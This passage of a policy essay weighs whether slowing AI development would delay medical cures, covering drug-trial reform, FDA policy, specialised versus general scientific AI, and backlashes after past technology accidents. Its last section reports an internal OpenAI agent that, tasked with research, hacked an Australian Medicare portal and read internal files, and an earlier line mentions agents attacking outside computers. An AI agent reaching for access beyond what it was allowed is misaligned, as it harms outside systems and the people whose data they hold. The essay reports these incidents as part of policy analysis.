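But most trials couldn't be as quick as RECOVERY. Covid patients died or recovered within weeks, and there were so many of them that the trial sometimes enrolled 500 in a day. Doctors also knew dexamethasone's side effects, so they could skip the early safety trials that a new molecule needs. Britain had a national health service with research nurses already in place, and its chief medical officers urged hospitals to take part. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would not have the quick results, the rapid enrollment or the known side effects.

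But such a trial could still have a short protocol, use routine health records and recruit in ordinary hospitals. The 1988 heart attack trial did much the same without a pandemic, and enrolled 17,187 patients. Cancer trials could also recruit much faster. According to HHS, more than 70% of cancer patients are willing to join a trial, but fewer than 5% receive treatment in one. Recruitment now takes about 16 months, so halving that would end a trial about eight months sooner.

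### One late-stage trial instead of two

The FDA has also cut the number of pivotal trials it normally expects for a new drug from two to one. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced the change in February 2026. BioPharma Dive reported that they wanted to end the "two-trial dogma", a standard from the 1960s. Under draft guidance issued in June, many drugs could rely on one rigorous trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results from a closely related disease.

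A second trial helps screen out useless drugs that passed the first by luck. By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would do that well by luck no more than one time in 40, so a useless drug has a one in 1,600 chance of passing two such trials. But a second trial also rejects some good drugs. If each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit, only 81% of effective drugs pass both.

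Suppose that 100 drugs reach phase 3 and half of them work. If the FDA required one trial for each drug, it would approve 45 effective drugs and about one useless one. If it required two, it would approve about 40 effective drugs and almost certainly no useless ones. Approving four or five more effective drugs seems worth approving one more useless one, unless that one is dangerous. But the calculation assumes that every trial is well run. A second trial, with different patients and hospitals, can also expose mistakes that aren't due to chance.

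The new policy may not save much time. Companies often run their two late-stage trials at the same time, so dropping one mainly saves money. Congress also changed the law in 1997 to let the FDA approve drugs based on one trial, and many companies have used this option. In BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, Kristen Hege, who develops cancer drugs, says she has never run two trials for an approval since debating the question with a colleague in the 1990s. BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) doubts that the policy will produce the "surge" in drug development that Makary predicted. The biggest change is likely to be for common chronic diseases, where companies still usually run two trials.

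### Treatments for very few patients

Some diseases are so rare that nobody could recruit enough patients for an ordinary trial. For example, a gene-editing treatment might correct a mutation that only one child is known to have. In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism" framework for such individualised therapies, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). The FDA would rely more on evidence that a treatment corrects the known cause of the disease, and less on comparing large groups of patients. HHS also wants companies to reuse manufacturing and safety data from one gene therapy when they apply to test the next.

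The reform could give these patients a treatment they would otherwise never get, so the months it saves understate its value to them. But it would do little to reduce deaths worldwide, because most people die of common diseases. In October, FDA (2026) announced a broader framework for rare diseases, beginning with a request for public comments and a meeting.

### An agency short of staff

Much of this programme consists of drafts, pilots and consultations, and the FDA still has to turn them into routine practice. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, after a mass exodus of staff the year before. Makary has left, and an acting commissioner was in charge by October. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported another change of leader on 1 December. Some analysts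 now expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration moves to increase early-stage clinical trials in boost to drugmakers* attributed slower approvals to a year of upheaval at the federal health agencies.

Reform can also be slow even when nobody opposes it. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate endpoint in osteoporosis trials, so that companies wouldn't have to wait for thousands of people to break bones. She says the science was good enough, but the data was split among companies, they had little reason to pay for work that would also help their competitors, and the regulatory process was long and opaque. If other surrogate endpoints take that long, reform will hardly lead to cures faster than the AI that Amodei expects within a few years.

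### Deaths from slow and hasty approval

Critics of the FDA have long tried to count the people who die because it approves drugs late. In 1985 Dale Gieringer compared American approvals with those in other countries in the *Cato Journal*, published by a libertarian think tank. He estimated that delays led to 21,000 to 120,000 American deaths a decade, while the FDA's extra caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. The width of the first range shows how uncertain such estimates are, since they depend on which drugs the author includes and how many patients would have taken them.

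Better evidence came from a 1992 law that charged drug companies fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Hiring reviewers therefore seems to have sped up approval with fairly little loss of safety, so the savings from leaving the present vacancies unfilled don't seem worth the slower reviews.

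Lowering the standard of evidence is riskier than hiring staff. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. That suppression was a surrogate endpoint, and it did not predict better survival. When researchers later ran a large randomised trial, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

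Hasty approval more often leaves patients with expensive drugs that don't help. Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval route has let companies sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint while they run a further trial. In 2024 Ian Liu and colleagues looked at 46 such cancer approvals that were more than five years old and found that only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in the later trial. A patient who takes one of the others may suffer side effects without benefit and miss a treatment that works.

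Full approval doesn't guarantee safety either. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after a six-month priority review, but its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that it had led to 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A large, simple trial soon after approval might have revealed the danger much earlier, so some reforms could make medicine both faster and safer.

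Even Gieringer's highest estimate is 12,000 deaths a year, less than 1% of all American deaths at the time. Approving finished drugs sooner would clearly be worthwhile, but it would leave most major diseases uncured. Reformers hope for a larger gain from drugs that companies now abandon, or never look for, because trials cost too much. Nobody has a reliable count of the people those drugs would have saved.

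### Why AI makes reform more valuable

Amodei also wants reform. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, discusses drug approval alongside a proposal to let the government block dangerous AI models. He says he worries more that regulators will delay AI's medical benefits than that they will miss serious risks from the new drugs. He repeats his warning that AI's discoveries will "jam or overload" the regulatory process, which typically takes seven to eight years, unless governments reform it.

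He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI analysis in place of some slow experiments. Simulations might eventually predict whether a drug is toxic, so that companies could test it on fewer animal species. They might also help companies find the right dose without trying many on patients. AI might also help find surrogate endpoints for ageing and brain diseases, whose trials would otherwise take decades. Under his plan, companies could use such methods as soon as they worked, without waiting years for the rules to change. He also wants faster approval routes for drugs that turn out to work extremely well.

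One of Amodei's suggestions is the synthetic control arm, which replaces some of the untreated patients in a trial with existing records or simulated patients. The RECOVERY trial shows why regulators should be careful with it. By chance, the patients who got dexamethasone were on average 1.1 years older than those who didn't. The drug appeared to cut deaths by about 11% before the researchers adjusted for age, and by 17% after. If such a small difference matters that much in a randomised trial, a comparison with old records could easily mislead, because those patients may differ in unrecorded ways. This would matter less for a drug that saved nearly everyone, which is the kind he hopes AI will find.

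Using AI to make regulators more efficient can't remove the need for reform. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) argues that the American delay is built into the regulatory process, so the FDA can't eliminate it by using AI within its existing rules. Teslo adds that better AI also depends on reform. Most drug-discovery systems learn from data on cells and animals, which are poor guides to what happens in people. Better systems would need data from many small human trials, which researchers can collect only as fast as the trials run. If she is right, quicker early trials would improve the AI as well as get its drugs to patients sooner.

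Covid provides a small example of AI and large trials working together. BenevolentAI used its AI system to identify baricitinib as a possible treatment, which researchers might otherwise have tested later or not at all. The RECOVERY trial later helped confirm that the drug saved lives. Doctors would have had much less reason to trust the AI's suggestion without large trials.

### What reform does to the argument against slowing AI

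The table uses the earlier example of a drug that nobody can find without an AI model due at the start of 2028. It shows when patients would get the drug if reform cut two years from testing and approval, and if a slowdown delayed the model by one year.

| | AI arrives in 2028 | AI arrives in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| No reform | mid-2036 | mid-2037 |
| Reform saves two years | mid-2034 | mid-2035 |

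A country that reformed its trials and slowed AI would get the drug a year earlier than a country that did neither, so reform could more than make up for a short slowdown. But with or without reform, patients get the drug a year later if the model is a year late. An accelerationist can accept everything Teslo says and reply that governments should reform trials and leave AI alone, since they can do both.

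Reform could even increase the number of deaths from a slowdown. While drugs are waiting for trials, a late AI model does less harm to patients, because researchers can test those drugs in the meantime. If cheaper trials cleared the queue, patients would lose that protection. Better trials would also turn more of AI's discoveries into treatments, so postponing those discoveries would do more harm.

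Reform shows that faster AI isn't the only way to get cures sooner, though it doesn't refute the medical argument against slowing AI. Governments can hire reviewers, simplify protocols and test old drugs whatever happens to frontier AI, and many patients would benefit. A politician who calls a 60-day wait for a new AI model intolerable but accepts 13 months of contracts and ethics reviews probably has other reasons for opposing the wait.

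Reform is also a much better substitute for a short delay in AI development than for a long one. Saving two years in trials would outweigh a one-year slowdown, at least for drugs like the one in the table, though the reform might not help the same patients the slowdown harmed. Reform would not make up for a decades-long ban if Amodei is right about how many cures only powerful AI can find.

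## Whether specialised scientific AI could deliver the cures with less risk

Many people who want to stop superintelligence still want AI to help find cures, so they propose restraining general systems while developers keep building specialised ones. If specialised systems could find most of the cures, slowing general AI would lead to few extra deaths, and the medical argument against a slowdown would be much weaker.

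The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, relies on this distinction. Its context note acknowledges that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". The Future of Life Institute organised the statement, and Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), written for the institute, says the statement's backers want controllable tools for specific problems in health and other fields. One signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, asked for the rapid development of AI that helps cure diseases. The prohibition would still let companies build general systems short of superintelligence, which doctors and researchers could also use.

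Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute and now runs it, wants tighter limits. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that AI is most dangerous when it is highly capable, general and autonomous at once. He would keep building what he calls Tool AI, which either lacks one of these properties or stays under guaranteed human control. A program that only predicts protein shapes qualifies because it is narrow. A system with wide knowledge might qualify if it only answered questions and took no actions.

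Aguirre thinks specialised AI tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. He says medicine already has talented researchers, so it needs better instruments for them more than it needs "a million digital geniuses". He concedes that "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases" and calls this a real drawback. But he says almost everyone would still enjoy the rewards if humanity waited until it could build stronger AI safely. That is true only if "everyone" includes people born later, because many people alive today would die during a long wait.

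### A general system without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues propose a different plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Their "Scientist AI" would be a general system that could know about every field of science, but it would have no goals and take no actions. Its safety is supposed to come from this lack of agency.

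The design has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system averages the predictions of all the plausible theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well.

To help with research, the system would suggest the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty the most. Suppose that two theories of why a tumour resists a drug are equally likely. An experiment that would give opposite results under the two theories would settle which is right and yield one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, whereas an experiment that would give the same result under both would not help to choose between them, however interesting the result. People would run the experiment and add the result to the data, and the system would then update its theories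 and suggest another experiment.

In July 2026 LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio set up to build this system, published *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, a mathematical argument that training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals if certain assumptions hold. The argument doesn't cover misuse of the predictor or more capable agents built on top of it. LawZero expects the system to help with medical discoveries, but hasn't yet shown that a Scientist AI would be as useful to researchers as an ordinary general model. When Bengio and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only on fairly small problems within single fields.

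Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Future of Life Institute's Futures Program, questions whether medicine needs more intelligence. Her first recommendation in the summary of her 2026 essay, *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, is to fund and expand the AI tools that are already making progress. She thinks these work best when experts apply them to well-defined problems with good data. In an interview, *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she argued that too much money goes to computing power and too little to measuring biology and building datasets. This conclusion suits her institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but Koller and Ricks also think gaps in biological knowledge are a major obstacle.

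### What AlphaFold did and didn't speed up

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known specialised scientific AI. It predicts the shape a protein takes when its chain of small molecules, called amino acids, folds up. The shape affects what the protein does in the body and which drugs can attach to it.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2 works. A user enters a protein's sequence of amino acids, and the program also uses similar sequences from related proteins, which contain clues about the protein's shape. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch when the protein folds.

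The program builds a table of how each pair of amino acids is related and repeatedly adjusts it to make the entries consistent with each other. For example, the distances between any three amino acids have to form a possible triangle. It then treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts them all at the same point, and moves and turns them into a folded protein. It runs the result through the whole process several more times to improve it. It outputs a three-dimensional position for every atom except the hydrogens, and a score for how reliable each part of the prediction is.

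In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold predicted the positions of proteins' backbone atoms with a typical error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms. But AlphaFold can't read a medical paper or determine whether a protein causes a disease.

Working out one protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, so the release of hundreds of thousands of AlphaFold's predicted structures in July 2021 was very valuable to biologists. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) measured what biologists did with these predictions. They studied about 550,000 proteins, of which only around 8% already had an experimental structure. AlphaFold revealed little about those proteins, so Hill and Stein used them as a comparison group for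 the rest.

Basic research on the proteins without a known structure rose by 16–25% relative to the comparison group after the release, and by 35–40% by 2024. But the two economists found no sign of an increase in early drug research, which they measured by counting published tests of whether molecules act on a protein. That result is uncertain because the data are noisy and drug companies leave many of their tests unpublished.

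AlphaFold didn't replace laboratory work on protein structures. Biologists went on publishing experimental structures at almost the same rate, but often used AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* reports that by the end of the study, biologists were using an AlphaFold prediction as a template for more than half of the structures that had no similar experimental structure to work from.

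Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45–49% more experimental structures, which seems to be a much larger effect. But the most productive biologists were the most likely to adopt AlphaFold, so some of them might have submitted more anyway. Google DeepMind supported the evaluation, although Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods.

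One possible reason for the lack of new drug research is that biologists had already found the structures of the most useful proteins. Hill and Stein doubt this, because drugs might be able to target as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that a structure isn't enough, because somebody has to show with cells and animals that the protein matters in a disease before a company looks for a drug.

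AlphaFold predicted protein structures very accurately, but three years later it still hadn't visibly led to more drug research on the proteins whose structures it revealed. This is a reason to doubt that specialised AI will quickly produce cures. It is only a weak reason to expect general AI to do better, because a general system would need the same cell and animal experiments.

Newer specialised systems take on later steps in drug design. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, described a system that one scientist compared to an "AlphaFold 4", but the company has kept it proprietary. Callaway (2026) quotes Gabriele Corso, who leads the nonprofit Boltz and co-developed the rival system Boltz-2, as saying that researchers can still make many improvements with existing public data. YuelDesign, from the University of Virginia, designs drug molecules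 for proteins that change shape as the drug attaches. Most earlier methods treated the protein as rigid, according to Singh, in *LLM in Life Sciences News Tracker*.

These systems should produce better molecules, but the phase 2 results so far suggest that choosing the right target is the larger problem. Specialised AI can also help choose targets, as it did for rentosertib, but one promising drug doesn't show that it can do so reliably.

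### The work that needs general ability

Someone choosing a drug target has to read many papers, decide which hypothesis to fund, plan experiments and interpret surprising results. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* says AlphaFold suited its problem because the problem was holding back a whole field, had a huge number of possible solutions and came with good training data. But there is no database of diseases and their correct hypotheses on which to train an AI to choose targets.

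If the remaining work needs general ability, restraining general AI would deprive patients of the kind of AI they most need. Marcus, who is usually sceptical of the industry, partly agrees. In *F Cancer*, he supports much of Javorsky's essay but thinks that beating cancer will also require deeper forms of AI.

Two papers published in *Nature* in May 2026 show what general models can already contribute. One describes Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that uses general language models to read papers, propose hypotheses and analyse data. FutureHouse tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear waste, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the suggestions in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the results and proposed further experiments.

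The AI system Robin eventually picked ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for glaucoma, as a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, according to ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026). Nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for this disease. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues report in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2026) that the experimental checks included tests on human retinal cells.

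The other system is Google's Co-Scientist. Several AI agents propose hypotheses, criticise and improve them, and pit them against each other in a kind of tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* calls it a general-purpose system, although the researchers tested it mainly in biomedicine. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that tests on cells supported its suggestions of existing drugs for leukaemia.

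These are early results. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) called the hypotheses largely straightforward, since they were mostly that a certain drug would work for a certain disease. A drug that works on cells in a dish often fails in patients, and Nature Asia (2026) notes that the treatments would still need animal tests and clinical trials. Ripasudil has a head start, as baricitinib did, because doctors already use it.

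Still, general AI did the reading, suggested the hypotheses and planned some of the experiments, which supports the objection to relying on specialised systems alone but doesn't show that the work needs stronger general AI than already exists. Both teams first described their systems in 2025, and the general models available at the end of 2026 are much more capable than the ones they started with.

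### Stopping at the models that exist now

Governments could stop developers from training stronger general models but let researchers use the existing ones freely. Existing models could read the literature and plan experiments, specialised systems could predict structures and design molecules, and people could run the laboratories.

How much patients would lose if AI development stopped depends on how much further stronger models would speed up drug discovery. The table uses the earlier example of a drug that needs four years of discovery and eight years of trials and approval, and assumes that future AI would make discovery ten times faster. It shows what would happen if development stopped at models that make discovery two, three or five times faster.

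| Speed-up in discovery | Years of discovery | Total wait in years | Share of the tenfold saving kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.0 | 10.0 | 56% |
| 3 times | 1.3 | 9.3 | 74% |
| 5 times | 0.8 | 8.8 | 89% |
| 10 times | 0.4 | 8.4 | 100% |

Nobody has reliably measured which row describes today's models. Even a threefold speed-up, though, would keep about three-quarters of the time saved, because the first improvements remove most of the time spent on discovery. Patients would wait about 11 months longer than with the stronger AI.

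The table leaves out two ways stronger AI might help. It might choose better targets, so that fewer drugs fail in phase 2. It might also find treatments that current models never could, such as one that stops ageing, and patients would then go without the whole benefit for as long as the freeze lasted. Stopping at current models is therefore a good answer to people who worry about slower progress on familiar diseases, but it does little to answer Barnett, who is thinking of treatments for ageing.

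Present models would also become more useful during a freeze. Aguirre thinks people have used only a small part of what existing AI can do. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes AI systems that work with automated laboratories and says the agency is seeing only the "early shoots". Better laboratories and data could improve the results for years without a stronger general model. With these gains, waiting longer for superintelligence would do less harm.

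But more hypotheses wouldn't always help. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that scientists won't invest in testing an AI system's idea unless they have good reason to expect a result. If laboratories can already get more plausible ideas than they can test, a stronger model would help mainly by picking better ones to test.

A freeze wouldn't make AI safe either. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers in 2026 were already in use, and an agent that can plan drug experiments could also plan something harmful. Developers can also make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools or more computation for each question. Aguirre would therefore limit how fast AI systems run as well as how much computation goes into training them. The limit on speed might also restrict medical researchers who wanted to run thousands of agents at once.

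### Misuse of biological models

Specialised systems are much less likely than general agents to take control from people, because a program that only predicts protein shapes has no way to plan a takeover. But people could still misuse them, and a specialised biological model might be more useful than a chatbot to someone who wanted to make something harmful.

Hill and Stein note that Google DeepMind and its partner left virus proteins out of the public AlphaFold database for safety reasons. The omission made the database less useful to people developing antiviral drugs, although researchers could run the published program themselves.

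Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could use a Scientist AI to design biological weapons. They suggest using another copy of the system to estimate the risk of harm and block dangerous answers, but say that society would also need laws and treaties. Aguirre thinks a system with expert knowledge of viruses might need stricter regulation than a narrow, non-autonomous system normally would. So exempting all biological AI would be a mistake, even if the only aim was to help patients.

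### Whether a rule could separate the two

The easiest thing to regulate is the amount of computation used in training. Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth as much training computation as GPT-4. That is far below even the approval threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so governments could restrict the largest general models without affecting AlphaFold.

Some specialised models are much larger, though. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so it would break the treaty's ceiling unless governments made an exception. Developers can also use relatively little computation to train a small general model to imitate a larger one, so some models that can do nearly everything would stay below the ceiling.

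A regulator could instead look at the training data. A model trained only on protein sequences can't write computer code or deceive anyone in conversation, however large it is. An exemption for such models would be fairly easy to define, and inspectors could check the data. The exemption wouldn't cover Robin, because a system that reads medical papers has to understand language. If developers could train new general models as long as they called them medical, almost any company could claim the exemption. A safer rule would let medical researchers use existing general models and exempt only new models trained on scientific data.

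Aguirre would also make developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems legally liable for any harm, even if nobody could prove that they had been careless. Developers could avoid this strict standard by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could reliably control it. This would give companies a financial reason to build tools for specific jobs, and regulators wouldn't have to set every limit in advance.

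Autonomy is hard to rule out, however. Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and connecting it to software that carries out the answers. A customer could therefore make a system autonomous even if its developer built it in good faith to be passive. The rule would have to cover how people use the system as well as how the developer trained it.

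### Chips, money and staff

Restraining general AI might also unintentionally hold back specialised AI. AlphaFold came from a company that was trying to build general AI, and it borrowed ideas from language models. Jumper and colleagues used a version of attention, which language models use to calculate how relevant the parts of a text are to each other. They also trained AlphaFold to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as some language models learn by filling in missing words. If general research had stopped ten years earlier, AlphaFold might have arrived later or worked less well. A broad ban on research into better algorithms could likewise delay or weaken AlphaFold's successors.

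Investors also pay for many of the chips and researchers because they expect general AI to make money. If a ban removed that prospect, some of the money would leave AI altogether. Aguirre expects companies to turn to smaller, more specialised systems. Some probably would, since those systems can make money too, but a new drug takes far longer to bring in revenue than a new chatbot.

On the other hand, a slowdown would free up chips and skilled people for other work, and specialised systems often need relatively few of either. Boltz, a small nonprofit, can compete with Isomorphic in predicting how drugs attach to proteins. LawZero started with about $30 million in donations, according to Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic 'Scientist AI' as a guardrail*. The leading companies spend vastly more than that on general models.

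The scarcest resource may be data. Companies have little reason to pay for a public database like the one AlphaFold learned from, because their competitors could use it for free, so governments would probably have to pay for it. Aguirre proposes a national programme of AI for science that would involve the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. If a government slowed general AI without funding anything like this, it would be relying on private investors to build the specialised systems meant to protect patients from the delay.

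## Whether accidents and public backlash would delay the benefits more

Rushing AI development could also delay cures. If an AI system caused a serious accident, governments might ban the technology, hospitals might stop trusting it and investors might invest elsewhere. This could delay cures longer than a planned slowdown would have, so even someone who cared only about speed would have a reason to be careful.

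This argument concerns accidents that frighten the public but that society can still respond to, not extinction. It assumes that such an accident would cause a long delay and that slower AI development would make one less likely. Earlier technologies give some idea of how long such delays last, but they are a poor guide to how many AI accidents slower development would prevent.

### Gene therapy

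In September 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania injected Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disease, with a virus carrying a working copy of the gene he needed. He had a mild form of the disease, which he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and he died four days later. The FDA found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and in January 2000 it suspended all trials at the university's gene therapy institute. Several other institutions stopped similar trials. James Wilson, who ran the institute, later accepted restrictions that kept him from leading human trials until 2010.

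The FDA didn't approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger's death. His death probably doesn't explain the whole delay, though people sometimes blame it for all 18 years. Doctors had been testing gene therapies since 1990 without a clear success. In 2000 a team in Paris reported that it had restored the immune systems of children born without working ones. The treatment later gave several of them leukaemia, and the FDA halted nearly 30 trials in early 2003. Biotech shares had also crashed in 2000, so investors had other reasons to leave.

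The main obstacle was the lack of a safe way to deliver the genes. Wilson's laboratory spent the following years looking for better viruses, and found the one used in Zolgensma, which the FDA approved in 2019 for babies with a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The field may have lost several years of trials and investment because of Gelsinger's death, but it spent some of that time on work it needed to do anyway. Acting on the earlier side effects would probably have taken only months.

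### Nuclear power

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. It released little radiation and nobody is known to have died from the accident, but American regulators stopped issuing full-power licences for over a year and then demanded expensive changes to plants under construction. Utilities didn't start building another reactor until 2013.

The decline had begun before the Three Mile Island accident, however. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and many plants went far over budget. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The accident made the industry's problems worse, but nobody can say how many reactors Americans would have built without it.

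The later accidents had clearer effects. After Chernobyl in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power, and the country closed its last reactors by 1990. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident in 2011, shut them all down afterwards, and had restarted only 14 by early 2025. Germany's decision to close its reactors was only partly a response to Fukushima, because an earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase them out.

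Other countries reacted differently to the same accidents. France kept building after Three Mile Island and eventually got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. China paused approvals of new plants for about 19 months after Fukushima. Delays were longest in countries where nuclear power already had strong opponents or high costs, or where the accident had happened.

A backlash can lead to deaths. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution from the coal plants that replaced some of the lost electricity.

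### Genetically modified crops

Europe turned against genetically modified crops without any accident involving them. In 1996 the British government, which had told people for years that beef was safe, admitted that some people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. Modified soybeans from the United States began arriving in Europe the same year. Many Europeans no longer trusted official assurances about food, and campaigners and some farmers opposed the new crops for other reasons. The European Union approved no new modified crops from late 1998 until 2004. European farmers still grow only one commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

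In 2000, campaigners in the United States found StarLink, a genetically modified maize approved only as animal feed, in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products, but investigators never confirmed that the maize had caused the allergic reactions people reported. American farmers kept planting modified crops, which now account for more than 90% of the country's maize and soybeans.

The European case weakens the argument that care prevents a backlash, since seed companies couldn't have prevented that one by testing their seeds for longer. An AI company could likewise be hurt by a rival's mistake or by public anger about jobs.

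Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, is the usual example of such opposition harming health. Researchers announced it in 2000, the Philippines approved it for farming in 2021, and a court revoked the approval in 2024. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay had already led to the loss of at least 1.4 million life-years in India. But opponents are responsible for only part of the delay, because the first version contained too little beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and breeders needed years to produce plants with good yields.

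Europeans with diabetes kept using insulin made by genetically modified bacteria even when opposition to genetic engineering was at its height. Hospitals also kept using radioactive materials after Chernobyl. People seem much more willing to accept a distrusted technology when it treats their own illness, so AI programs that read medical scans might survive a backlash. But a ban on training stronger models would delay any cures that depended on them.

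### Commercial aviation

Air travel kept growing despite many crashes. In early 1954 two British Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in flight within three months of each other. Britain grounded the plane, and investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin. A redesigned Comet entered service in October 1958, the same month as Boeing's first jet airliner, which had benefited from the published findings. The Comet's maker lost four years and most of its market, but the crashes delayed jet travel as a whole much less.

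Accidents also led to better rules. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration and put it in charge of air traffic. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, American regulators grounded that model for 20 months while other planes kept flying. The number of airline passengers rose from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. MIT researchers found that passengers' risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

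Aviation had some advantages that AI may lack. Passengers got an obvious benefit from every flight, and investigators could usually work out why a plane had crashed. AI developers often can't explain why a model misbehaved, which makes it harder to assure the public that the next one won't. But a company or government can withdraw a single AI model, just as regulators could ground one type of plane without stopping the rest.

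### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and someone had asked it to research medical spending. It turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

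OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach made it worse politically. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for public tip-offs, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. He announced a taskforce to review the incident, and said its lessons would inform the government's planned AI legislation.

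By November the response had grown to include plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator with the power to impose large penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government had also accepted all 18 recommendations from the review, including one to consider a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm. Albanese acknowledged that the direct effects of the breach had been minor. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) said the new standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia and would require quick reports of misaligned behaviour.

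Little of this is in force yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the published review creates no new reporting duty and sets no start date. The government expects to legislate in 2027.

There is no sign so far that the breach has slowed medical AI in Australia. Albanese mentioned AI's promise of "breakthroughs in health" at the press conference where he disclosed the breach, and in November he again said that Australia wanted AI's benefits. The rules for medical uses are also being handled separately. *Keep Australians safe*, a government page on AI policy, lists reviews of AI in healthcare and in medical device software with separate origins. The planned standards target companies that build frontier models, not hospitals that use a program to read scans.

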